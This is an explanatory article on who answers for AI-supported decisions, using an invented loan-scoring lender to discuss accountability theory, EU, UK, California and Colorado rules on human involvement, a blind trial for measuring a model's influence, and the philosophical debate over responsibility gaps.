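# Accountability for AI-Supported Decisions: From Transparency, Explanation and Review to Answering for the Outcome

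## What accountability means and why it comes last

Accountability for AI-supported decisions concerns who must answer when an organisation uses an AI system's output to help decide something about a person or another organisation. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, employers to rank candidates, public agencies to assess benefit claims and hospitals to suggest treatments. Often a person still makes or approves the final choice, but the decision still counts as AI-supported. Governments and researchers have proposed safeguards for these decisions, including transparency, explanation, human review and record-keeping. These safeguards should lead to accountability, which means that somebody explains the decision to a person or body that can judge it, and the judgement has some effect.

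An invented lender serves as a worked example. It receives 10,000 loan applications a year and uses a scoring model bought from a software company. The model recommends refusing 3,000 of the applicants. Loan officers make the decisions, and they refuse 2,910 of those 3,000 people (97%) and depart from the recommendation in the other 90 cases. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own decisions, and the software company is the provider. Each refusal is an adverse decision, one that denies, ends or reduces something a person sought or had. One refused applicant writes to ask why they were refused and who answers for the decision.

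### An actor and a forum

Much of the writing on accountability starts from a definition by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) wanted a way to establish whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable to anyone, and the word's loose use as a term of approval was too vague for that. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever the actor owes the account to, such as a court, a regulator, an ombudsman, a board of directors or sometimes a journalist. Recent work on AI also starts from this definition, including *No One to Blame* (2026), which deals with AI agents that pursue open-ended goals with little supervision,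 and *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models.

The forum need not be the actor's boss. The lender's board can call in its managers to explain the lending it delegated to them, but a court can also call the lender to account without having delegated anything to it.

Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, condenses the relationship into three phases: information, explanation or justification, and possible consequences. In the first, the actor tells the forum what happened, because the forum nearly always knows less. The lender would disclose that a model scored the application, what data went in, what the model recommended and what the officer decided. In the second, the actor gives reasons and the forum can challenge them. The forum might ask why a short employment history weighed so heavily, whether the lender thinks that acceptable, and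 on what grounds. Bovens called this stage debate. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, observes that work on accountable AI usually covers the request for information and the response to it, but often leaves out any discussion between the two sides.

The third phase has caused the most argument. Bovens held that the possibility of consequences, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He deliberately avoided the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries can be very effective in getting people redress even though they cannot punish anyone, and because a forum may also approve of what it finds. The consequence can be a fine, a damages award, or just the bad publicity of having to explain oneself on camera. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. He also reports the political scientist Staffan Lindberg's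 narrower view that the only sanction that belongs to accountability is the one for failing to give an adequate answer. In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi treat an arrangement with no enforcement as a surrogate for accountability that still has some value. Bovens's version is the most useful for the lender because it includes an ombudsman who can only make recommendations and excludes a complaints desk that reads the applicant her file but can change nothing.

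All these versions share a core of answerability, the duty to give an account when someone entitled to it asks. (Novelli and colleagues, like *LAAF*, use "answerability" for the whole relationship.) The account comes after the event, which distinguishes accountability from control in general. A credit policy that tells officers when to refuse credit controls them before anyone has explained a decision. Still, people who expect questions tend to change what they do beforehand, and Bovens counted this anticipation among the effects of accountability.

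### Responsibility, liability and good behaviour

English speakers often use "accountable" and "responsible" interchangeably, and several languages, including French, German and Japanese, have no separate word for "accountable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* sets out four senses of responsibility from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: having the duties of a role, causing an outcome, being liable for it, and having the capacities that make a person a fit subject for blame. The loan officer has a role-responsibility to assess applications properly. She may also be a cause of a wrongful refusal, along with the people who built and bought the model.

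She can be responsible in both ways without anybody asking her anything. Novelli and colleagues distinguish moral responsibility, which can rest on a person's own judgement of her conduct, from accountability, which requires scrutiny from outside. Being accountable only to oneself therefore amounts to not being accountable. A person can also be accountable without being responsible. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) points out that an institution may designate someone as accountable who did not directly cause the harm, because that person holds a senior post, has the money to pay, or is the one able to explain. The lender's chief executive, for example, may have to answer for an application without ever having seen it.

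In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll (2020) describes a process in which the organisation first keeps records, the records then support an account, and the forum finally uses the account to decide who deserves praise or blame. Finding the responsible person is part of the purpose of this process, so no one needs to settle who is to blame before it starts.

Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or undergo punishment. It can exist without moral fault. Under strict liability, a party pays for a harm however careful it was. Software companies routinely disclaim liability in their terms of service, but Cooper and colleagues argue that the companies remain morally responsible and still need to answer for their systems. So if the lender's contract puts every loss from a bad score on the lender, it settles who pays but not whether the provider should have to explain the score. An earlier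 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that people conflate responsibility with liability all the time, and so lose sight of answerability.

"Accountable" can also be simply a compliment. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue: a willingness to act openly, fairly and responsively. He cites a survey of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, in which 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term had "accountability" in the title, and most of them hardly used the word again. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) draws the same contrast, between Bovens's relationship and a quality that an actor may have whether or not any forum exists. Someone interested in the virtue looks for bad conduct, while someone interested in the mechanism looks for gaps in the arrangements through which others can call the actor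 to account. A lender with polite staff and an honest website could do well when judged on virtue even if nobody had the power to make it justify a refusal, so a loan applicant needs the mechanism.

### From transparency to accountability

In official documents on AI, the terms transparency, interpretability, explainability and accountability overlap and are sometimes used as synonyms. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, put them in order by asking when in the process each one arises and which side must act first. They call information "push" if the operator offers it without a request, and "pull" if somebody has to demand it.

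Transparency comes first. Without being asked, the operator discloses that the system exists, what it is for, what data it uses and, in general terms, how it works. The lender might state on its application form that a model scores every applicant and list the kinds of data the model uses. This information is the same for everyone and is available from the start.

Interpretability, or intelligibility, means that people can understand what the operator has disclosed. This is also on the push side. In the lay sense, the information is interpretable if it makes sense to an ordinary reader. In the technical sense, a model is interpretable if a person can follow how its inputs produce its outputs. Models are most interpretable in the technical sense when they are linear, monotonic or sparse. In a linear model, each extra unit of debt moves the score by the same amount. In a monotonic model, more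 debt always moves the score in the same direction, though not necessarily by the same amount. A sparse model has few enough inputs for a person to keep them all in mind. A provider could disclose the complete workings of a model with thousands of interacting inputs, and the lender would have transparency without interpretability.

Explainability also requires the operator to select from that material and put it in a form that a particular audience can use. Williams and colleagues place it halfway between push and pull, since an organisation may give reasons unprompted and may also have to respond when somebody wants more. They draw on British guidance that separates explanations of the process (how the organisation designed and governs the system) from explanations of the outcome (what happened in this case). The applicant who asks "why?" is asking about the outcome, so a paragraph on how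 carefully the lender chose its model would not answer the question.

One weakness of an explanation is that the explainer chooses what to include. Reviewability addresses this by letting someone else get the information needed to examine how the organisation made the decision and whether it was lawful, including whatever the organisation would have left out. It is the first step that is wholly "pull", meaning that the reviewer seeks out the information rather than relying on what the organisation offers. The reviewer might be an outside body or the lender's own audit team.

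The last step is accountability, where the organisation answers to a forum for all of this and for the decision itself.

Williams and colleagues treat record-keeping, which they call traceability, as running alongside the other steps rather than as one of them, because it supplies the evidence for each. They largely set it aside as beyond the scope of their article, which leaves a gap in their scheme because the later steps fail without it. If the lender replaced its model in March and kept no copy, nobody can test what the lender says in June about a refusal in February.

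"Push" describes the direction in which information moves and implies no duty to send it. Williams and colleagues say explicitly that any such duty has to come from a legal framework, which is a large part of why they think the last step matters so much.

### Why the last step governs the others

They give two reasons. The narrow one is that a principle of transparency has little practical effect unless someone can hold an organisation to account for failing to be transparent, and the same goes for interpretability and review. The broader one is that the earlier steps of disclosure, giving reasons and providing access to records give a forum material for working out whether the organisation acted properly. Williams and colleagues quote an English judge, Stephen Sedley, who listed the uses of giving reasons in a 1994 case. Giving reasons concentrates the decision-maker's mind, and the reasons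 either show that the issues got proper attention or "alert the recipient to a justiciable flaw in the process", meaning one a court can act on.

The earlier steps still have value where no forum exists. Lawyers have long distinguished fair procedure's instrumental value in producing better decisions from its value as a mark of respect for the person concerned. Williams and colleagues accept both. An applicant who learns why the lender refused her has gained something even if she can't act on it, though she would probably like to be able to.

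If the account at the end determines what the earlier steps must supply, an organisation should work out what that account requires before designing those steps. Williams and colleagues would have it first decide whether the accountability is for compensation, punishment, public reassurance or better incentives, and then settle who is accountable, to whom, for what, by what standard and how. Different accounts call for different material. The lender owes the applicant reasons about her own case in plain language. A court hearing a discrimination claim would want to know how refusals fell across different groups and what the lender tested before it bought the model, and the court's disclosure rules would determine what the lender has to hand over. The board might ask only whether the officers were right in the 90 cases where they departed from the model. The lender can meet few of these requests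 if it starts work only when the letter arrives. Some of the material exists only if somebody saved it when the officer decided, and some would have been easiest to get from the provider before the lender signed the contract.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI* takes much the same position from the perspective of system builders. It gives priority to what a team does before any decision takes effect, an approach it calls accountability-by-design. In its example, a team selecting data for a model records who made each choice and why. The Institute treats explanations given afterwards as a necessary fallback.

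Designing backwards also carries a risk. Bovens reports what some researchers call the accountability trap, in which officials under frequent scrutiny get better at satisfying their forums but no better at their jobs. A lender could similarly write impeccable refusal letters for badly made decisions. Designers can presumably avoid this by working back from the questions a sceptical forum would ask about the decision, and worrying less about the paperwork it likes to receive.

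### Why transparency is not enough

Transparency is the step that people most often mistake for the whole of accountability. Bovens objects that an organisation can publish everything without any particular forum having the task of examining it, so nobody asks questions or reaches a judgement. Kun adds that understanding how a powerful system works does not reduce its operator's power over the people it affects. Busuioc points out that when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to a prediction, a user can inspect every weight and still have no idea why the system made that prediction.

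She nonetheless regards transparency as necessary, and a Wisconsin case supports her view. A trial judge referred to a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing a man to six years in prison. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the court nor the defendant knew how the program had produced the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found no breach of the defendant's right to due process. The courts gave him a forum with real power, but without knowing the method he could not tell them what was wrong with the score.

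Outsiders can sometimes investigate a system without the operator's help. Journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, compared COMPAS scores with who went on to reoffend and published evidence of racial bias without seeing the source code. The company felt obliged to issue a rebuttal. So the sequence describes what each step draws on, but real disputes can skip parts of it. ProPublica still needed the scores and the outcomes, which an applicant with one refusal letter doesn't have.

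### Two things to account for

Even full disclosure about a model covers only part of a decision that a person made with its help. Busuioc calls these mixed decisions and argues that each one needs an account on two levels. The first covers the model's design, its data, the trade-offs its makers built in, and how it produced the output in question. The second covers what the person did with that output.

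At the lender, the first part would explain why the model put the applicant among the 3,000, but not why she ended up among the 2,910 rather than the 90. Someone with a very similar score may have got a loan because an officer noticed something in the file, and the applicant can fairly ask what it was and whether anyone looked for it in hers. The second part is not enough on its own either. "An experienced officer reviewed your application and refused it" may be true, but it leaves out that the file reached the officer with a recommendation to refuse. The 97% agreement does not by itself show whether officers were following the model or would have refused the same people anyway.

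It is easy to leave out one of the parts. Novelli and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a bank loan. A customer holds the bank accountable for a creditworthiness algorithm that relies on discriminatory data, asks for an explanation and possibly gets the decision revised. The example is good but incomplete, because it doesn't include a loan officer.

For Busuioc, only people and organisations can be held accountable, and a model that is hard to understand does not excuse them. She holds managers responsible for buying tools that their staff can understand and explain, and individual decision-makers responsible for outcomes, even when they defer to the model's output. She is writing about public bodies, whose legitimacy depends on their duty to give reasons. A private lender's duties would have to come from another source, such as credit or data protection law. The practical difficulty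 is much the same in both settings. The provider knows how the model works but has never heard of the applicant, while the officer knows how she handled the file but may not know how the score was produced. The applicant has written to the lender, which is the only party that deals with both.

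## How to tell whether the AI influenced a decision

The lender could tell the applicant that a loan officer decided and the model only advised, which is true of every application it handles. Whether this exempts the lender from laws on automated decisions depends on where she lives, because those laws generally apply only once the AI's part in a decision passes some threshold. Below the threshold, the lender still has duties under ordinary credit and discrimination law, but using the model adds no others. It does not have to tell her what the model recommended, and she has no right to have another person review the case.

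Colorado includes the threshold in the definition that determines who has duties. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, defines "deploying" a system as using it in a way that materially influences a consequential decision. A company whose system has less influence than that is not deploying it under this definition, even if staff often look at the scores.

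So an organisation has good reason to overstate its staff's part in a decision. The applicant can hardly contradict it, since she doesn't know what was on the officer's screen or how long the officer spent on her file.

### Four legal thresholds

The oldest of the four thresholds is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Because of the word "solely", the right does not cover decisions in which a person took a real part. European data protection regulators said in 2018 guidelines that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person involved must have the authority and competence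 to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

Under this test, the lender's position depends on what its officers do. If they read each file and can overrule the model, the refusals are probably outside Article 22, even with 97% agreement. The 90 departures help the lender because they show that officers can overrule the model and sometimes do. If officers confirm a screenful of recommendations at a time, the refusals are effectively automated.

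In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to companies that produce scores for others. A consumer in Germany who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring agency, how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it kept the weightings secret and said that its customers made the lending decisions. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were worried about a gap in protection, because the agency could deny making any decision, while the lender could say that a human had decided and would be unable to explain the score.

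The invented lender runs the model itself instead of receiving scores from another company. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't directly cover that arrangement, but its reasoning seems to apply. If a score that nearly always leads to refusal counts as a decision when an agency sends it to a bank, it would be strange for it not to count when the bank produces it with software it bought. A lender with 97% agreement would be unwise to rely on the word "solely". The court didn't explain how to tell whether a lender draws strongly on a score. The finding in the German case was about how often refusals followed poor scores, not how many refusals the scores caused.

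When the United Kingdom rewrote these provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it kept the word "solely" but defined a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as someone's finances or reliability. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Regulators had already interpreted the European text to mean much of this. If the lender's officers study the files and treat the score as one item among several, the provisions probably still don't apply to the lender. It is less clear whether they apply when an officer looks only at the score and a summary generated by the same model, since nearly everything she considers is profiling.

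California's rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the second phrase means a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

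Someone could check each part against the facts at the lender. An officer who has never learned what a score of 540 means fails the first part, and one who doesn't open the bank statements fails the second. One who needs a manager's signature to approve a loan against the recommendation may fail the third. But the test does not cover whether the output changed the decision. A trained officer with full authority who reads every file passes even if the recommendation sways her every time.

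California's rules may also not apply to the lender for reasons unrelated to the AI's influence. They cover only businesses above certain sizes, and the lender's 10,000 applicants a year are far below the threshold of 100,000 consumers or households. Unless the lender makes most of its money from selling or sharing personal information, it would need annual revenue above roughly $28 million to be covered. The state's privacy statute also exempts much of the information that lenders handle under federal financial privacy law.

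Colorado's SB 26-189 bases its test on the AI output rather than on the human. It covers technology whose output is used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual, and its duties apply if the output materially influences a consequential decision, such as one about a loan. To materially influence a decision, the output must be more than a de minimis (trivial) factor in it and must affect the outcome. The Colorado General Assembly excluded tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A program that put the applicant's bank statements in date order would not be covered, but the scoring model is. The duties apply to businesses of any size.

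CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, objected that this is a much lower threshold than California's. It asked for a presumption that the law does not cover general-purpose AI tools when a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the tool's output.

The table covers three ways an officer might have handled the applicant's file, assuming the lender otherwise falls within the scope of each law.

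| Threshold | She confirms the refusal without opening the file | She studies the file and the score, and refuses | She records her refusal before the score appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: "solely automated" | Met | Probably not met, unless the score itself counts as the decision under SCHUFA | Not met |
| UK: no "meaningful human involvement" | Met | Probably not met | Not met |
| California: "substantially replace" | Met | Not met, if she has the knowledge and authority | Not met |
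| Colorado: "materially influence" | Met | Presumed met, but the lender can offer evidence against it | Probably not met |

The laws differ mainly over the middle column, and that is how the lender would describe its own practice.

### Colorado's presumption of influence

The two elements in Colorado's statute don't specify how to establish that an output affected an outcome. In August the Colorado Department of Law proposed two alternative standards in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Both began from the same presumption of influence, according to the law firm Ogletree (2026), but they differed in what a company could offer to rebut it. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) thought the second would be easier for deployers to meet, and the department chose it for its October draft.

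Rule 6.1 of the October draft set three conditions for the presumption. The output had to be about the individual and "consistent with the outcome", and the decision-maker had to have reviewed it. All 2,910 of the lender's matching refusals would meet these conditions if the officers looked at the recommendation, but the 90 cases in which officers granted a loan against the recommendation would not.

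The draft also listed grounds for rebuttal. The deployer could show that it had consistently applied a hard cut-off. For example, the lender might refuse everyone whose income is below a fixed amount, whatever their score. The deployer could also show that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information, or it could rely on other evidence from the time of the decision, such as an officer's note giving her own reasons.

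Crenshaw (2026), writing to the department on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, welcomed these grounds but argued that the third condition, which relies on a match, "conflates correlation with causation". As written, it applies the presumption even to a trained reviewer who reaches the same answer as the tool on independent grounds. Good tools and good reviewers will often agree, so the condition penalises accuracy. It also weakens the incentive to pay for careful human review, because the company faces the same presumption however careful the review was. And the statute requires that the output affect the outcome, which a match doesn't establish. The Chamber wanted the department to delete the matching condition and ask directly about the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent work.

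The department adopted its rules on 19 November, and the trigger appears to have changed. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the adopted Rule 6.2, which applies the presumption where a system produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the deployer reviewed the output "before or during the decision-making process". The quoted wording contains no matching condition. If that is the whole trigger, the department made the deletion the Chamber asked for but also widened the presumption, which now applies even if the officer only looked at the score.

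The evidence a deployer can use to rebut the presumption now includes disagreement with the output. According to Staney, the deployer can also show that the person deciding independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output. It can also show that this person had enough time for the review, the authority to do it and expertise in the subject. In the rules' hiring example, the presumption still applies to a manager who looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. The rules were not yet final in early December, and a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI had put enforcement on hold.

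The lender could use its credit policy and training records, which are the same for every case, to show that the officer who refused the applicant had authority and expertise. Evidence that the officer reviewed the case independently and had time to do so has to come from her file. If the system logged that the officer opened the bank statements and spent 20 minutes on them, the lender would have a decent rebuttal. If nobody logged anything, it would have only the officer's word, months later, about one of thousands of files.

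Crenshaw is right that neither a match nor the fact that an officer looked at the score proves influence. But a presumption can apply without that proof, because it decides who loses when the evidence is missing. Here the lender has nearly all the evidence, including the file, the logs and the officer, while the applicant has a refusal letter. If she had to prove influence, the lender would do best to keep no record of how its officers work. Putting the burden on the lender gives it a reason to keep those records.

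Mistakes also have different consequences under the two presumptions. If the lender wrongly falls under the presumption, it sends an explanation and offers a review that the law did not strictly require. If the opposite presumption, which CCIA wanted for general-purpose tools, is wrongly applied, the applicant never learns there was anything to ask about. The first presumption settles only whether the law covers the tool. As Staney points out, it does not establish that anyone discriminated. Still, explanations and reviews for up to 2,910 people a year are a real expense, and the Chamber fairly complained that the department published no estimate of compliance costs.

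The grounds for rebuttal concern how the officer worked, and evidence of a careful review makes the AI's influence less likely but doesn't rule it out. An officer can spend 20 minutes on a file and still be swayed by a score she saw in the first ten seconds.

### Measuring influence with a blind trial

To find out how much the recommendation matters, the lender has to see what its officers do without it. Suppose that next year the model again recommends refusing 3,000 applicants. The lender picks 400 of those cases at random and gives them to its officers without the score, the recommendation or anything else that would reveal either. Their decisions on these cases take effect. In the other 2,600 cases, the officers see the recommendation as usual, and they again refuse 97%.

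Officers refuse 300 of the 400 blind cases, or 75%. Because the blind cases were chosen at random, the two groups should otherwise differ only by random variation. The difference of 22 percentage points therefore estimates the effect of showing officers the recommendation. In a full year of 3,000 such cases, that would be about 660 extra refusals.

With 400 cases, the 75% has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400), or about 2.2 points. The usual 95% range for the difference runs from about 18 to 26 points, or roughly 530 to 790 refusals a year. The recommendation clearly has an effect, but attributing all 2,910 matching refusals to it would overstate that effect more than fourfold, because officers working alone would have refused about 2,250 of the 3,000 anyway.

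This supports the Chamber's point about correlation, but the same numbers weaken a lender's claim that its officers exercise independent judgement. The officers would have granted about 750 of the 3,000 loans without the recommendation, but granted only 90 after seeing it. They therefore refused at least 660 of the 750 loans, or 88%, that they would otherwise have granted. A British regulator assessing whether human involvement was meaningful would learn more from the 88% than from the 97%.

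It would not prove that the officers were rubber-stamping. The score may reflect something in the data that they tend to miss, and a sensible officer should then change her mind. The trial measures how much the recommendation changes decisions, but not whether it persuaded the officers or they simply deferred to it. The lender could learn a little more by following the 100 people whose loans officers approved in the blind cases. If they repay about as well as its other borrowers, the recommendation has probably been leading officers to reject good applicants.

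A trial could also help a lender. If officers had refused 96% of the blind cases, the lender would have good evidence that the recommendation hardly mattered. It is unclear whether Colorado would accept that as a rebuttal in a particular case, because the evidence Staney lists is mostly about what the individual decision-maker did.

The design has limits as a measure of the overall effect. Officers who have worked with the model for years may have learned to decide as it does, so hiding the recommendation for one case would not remove all of the model's influence, and 22 points could be too low. If a few officers handled most of the blind cases, the uncertainty would be greater than the formula gives. The trial also leaves out the 7,000 applicants whom the model did not recommend refusing, and officers may be approving some of them because of the model. Measuring that effect would take a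 second sample. The 400 cases are also too few for most comparisons between groups. For a group with 50 people among the 400, the range on the blind refusal rate is about 12 points either way, so the lender could easily fail to notice that the recommendation affected one group more than another.

The trial also cannot show what happened in the applicant's own case. An officer decided it once, with the recommendation in view, and nobody can observe what the same officer would have decided without it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The trial does give odds: if the recommendation only ever pushed officers towards refusal, it changed the result in about 660 of the 2,910 refusals, or 23%. It may occasionally have had the reverse effect, perhaps by prompting an officer to look harder at a file. This could have happened in at most 90 cases, because officers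 granted only 90 loans against the recommendation. Each such case would mean one more refusal that the recommendation caused, so the upper limit is 750 refusals, or 26%. Sampling error makes both figures somewhat less certain.

For an applicant about whom nothing else is known, the chance that she was refused the loan because of the recommendation is about one in four. If she had to prove that this was more likely than not, she would lose, and so would each of the other 2,909 on the same evidence, although the trial indicates that about 660 of them would be right. This is a good reason for a presumption in the applicant's favour, but also for keeping the consequences modest, because a presumption that covers all 2,910 is wrong about roughly three in four of them, if influence means changing the result. It is reasonable to give four people an explanation and a second look to reach the one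 whose result changed, but paying damages to all four would be much harder to justify.

Details in her file would make it more or less likely that the recommendation changed the result. If she defaulted on a loan last year, an officer would probably have refused her anyway. If her income was comfortable and her only weakness was a short employment history, the recommendation is more likely to have made the difference. The lender could have two other officers decide her application without the score, but different people deciding at a later date might not decide as the original officer would have. It could truthfully tell her that an officer refused her after seeing a recommendation to refuse, that, based on the trial, such recommendations change the result in about a quarter of refusals, and that it does not know whether hers was one of them.

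## Whether anyone can be held accountable

The applicant may never learn whether the recommendation changed her result, but she can still ask who answers for it. Some philosophers think that certain outcomes of AI systems fall into a "responsibility gap", where no one involved meets the usual conditions for responsibility. If such gaps exist and cover accountability as well as blame, a forum could have complete records of a decision and still have nobody to question.

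### The responsibility gap

The argument in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with a condition that most people accept. A person is responsible for an action only if she has both foresight and control, which means she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives in light of them.

The operating manual for an ordinary machine determines who has control. It describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias applies this even to candles, so someone who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

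Learning machines upset this division because they change their own rules after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had adjusted its own settings in use, and nobody in the building had told it to ignore that floor. A system that learns by trial and error will inevitably make some errors, and its good average performance doesn't show what it will do in a particular case.

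The last premise is that society cannot realistically give up these machines, because they do things that simpler programs cannot. Matthias concludes that it will be unjust to hold anyone responsible for a growing number of harms. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so he means the conclusion to cover both.

He also describes the loss of control as gradual, which matters for the lender. A programmer can inspect every line of a conventional program. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, and people can find out what it has learned only by testing it. If it keeps learning while in use, earlier test results go out of date.

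Suppose the lender's model is a neural network that the provider trained once and then froze. Nobody can tell the reasons for a score from the weights. But the lender could have tested the model on thousands of past applications before using it. If it keeps that version, it can also run the applicant's file again next year and get the same score. The lender could therefore predict its model's behavior far better than the owner of the lift could predict the lift's. In a footnote, Matthias calls it the "trivial solution" to have a human expert verify each output and take responsibility for it. He rules it out for his example, a cancer-detection system meant for places with no pathologist. The lender does have experts, its loan officers, although they rarely depart from a recommendation to refuse.

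### Whether the gap exists

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that anyone has said when responsibility gaps occur. In his view, a gap exists only when a system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible for what it did. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. The vehicle's unpredictability doesn't excuse her, because sending it out unchecked was negligent. She would be even more clearly to blame if she had known the risk was high or had wanted to hurt someone.

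So gaps could arise only where everyone took due care. But people who take due care usually escape blame for harm done by ordinary machines too. Matthias himself gives the example of a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the cost. To show that autonomy makes a difference, anyone who believes in gaps would have to find conduct that deserves blame when a conventional machine causes the damage but not when an autonomous one does. Königs thinks nobody has found any.

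Königs doesn't rule gaps out altogether, but the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich denies that they arise. As Königs reports it, Himmelreich defines a gap as existing only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. If the lender replaced its model with a new underwriter who learned from the same past loans, she might also underrate people with short employment histories. Few people would blame her if she carefully applied what her employer taught her, so on this definition there would be no gap when the model made the same mistake. Königs objects that the answer depends on which human the model is compared with. An underwriter who should have known better would be to blame, and then there would be a gap.

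Königs's argument works well against anyone who offers autonomy as a blanket excuse. If the lender never checked how the model treats short employment histories, it can't plead that the scores were unpredictable. The argument is less helpful where people disagree about what due care requires, such as whether the lender should have tested for that pattern alone or for every combination of employment history, age and type of work. Until a court, regulator or profession sets a standard, a company that says it was careful enough will be hard to refute. Königs also sets aside harms to which many people contributed, and those are probably the lender's more common problem.

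In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists, and opposes both the pessimists who would restrict AI because of it and the optimists who want to bridge it. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility to a human, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target either, the demand to hold someone responsible was a mistake, so there is still no gap.

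This argument is persuasive about blame. If the applicant wants someone to resent, she may have to accept that there is no one. But in her letter she asked why the lender refused her and who answers for the decision, and both questions are reasonable even if nobody did anything wrong.

Königs's fallback position is that any gaps that do exist matter little, because careless people would still face blame, claims for damages and punishment, so everyone would still have a reason to take care. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs partly anticipated this objection. He writes that if "gap" means an absence that someone ought to fill, then his claim is that there are no gaps. The two therefore seem to disagree mainly about what "gap" means.

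### More than one gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the responsibility gap is a set of four problems: gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. At the lender, a culpability gap would mean that nobody deserves blame for the refusal, which is the problem that concerned Matthias. There would be a gap in moral accountability if the officer could not explain her decision because she didn't understand the score. Public accountability concerns public bodies and the people they answer to, so it would apply if a state benefits agency used the model. A gap in active responsibility would mean that nobody at the lender thought it was their job to prevent bad refusals.

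A European Commission report on autonomous vehicles, which Danaher also describes, includes a compensation gap, where nobody pays for the harm. The lender could compensate an applicant even if no one was to blame, and could owe her an explanation even if she had lost no money. Each gap also needs its own remedy. Teaching officers how the score works would help them explain their decisions, but it would not make anyone blameworthy for an error nobody could have foreseen.

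Danaher thinks we should welcome some of these gaps. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet. For example, a doctor with the time and equipment to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, fails one of them whichever she chooses. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Passing it to another person moves the guilt to them, whereas a machine could make the choice without suffering. But we get that benefit only if we don't then insist on holding a human responsible. Danaher limits the claim to some cases and accepts that some systems make tragic choices more burdensome.

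Loan refusals are rarely tragic in this sense. The lender can usually approve one good applicant without turning down another, so its officers face few dilemmas that a machine could spare them. A charity dividing up a fixed hardship fund would be a better example. Even there, Danaher's argument supports sparing the caseworker guilt, but it doesn't obviously excuse the charity from explaining how it ranks people or why it uses a machine to do so.

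### Barriers to finding the person at fault

Sometimes a person is at fault but nobody can establish who. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability that computers create, and in 2022 Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues applied them to machine learning.

She called one barrier the problem of many hands. Different people frame the task, choose the data, train the model, select a version, put it to use and monitor it. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model that another company trained, which involves still more people. Suppose the lender's model underrates people with short employment histories because a data supplier included few of them in the training data. An engineer at the provider thought the overall accuracy was good enough, a manager at the lender chose the cut-off, and an officer followed the recommendation. Each of them can blame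 somebody else. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think tracing such a harm is a technical challenge that people can meet.

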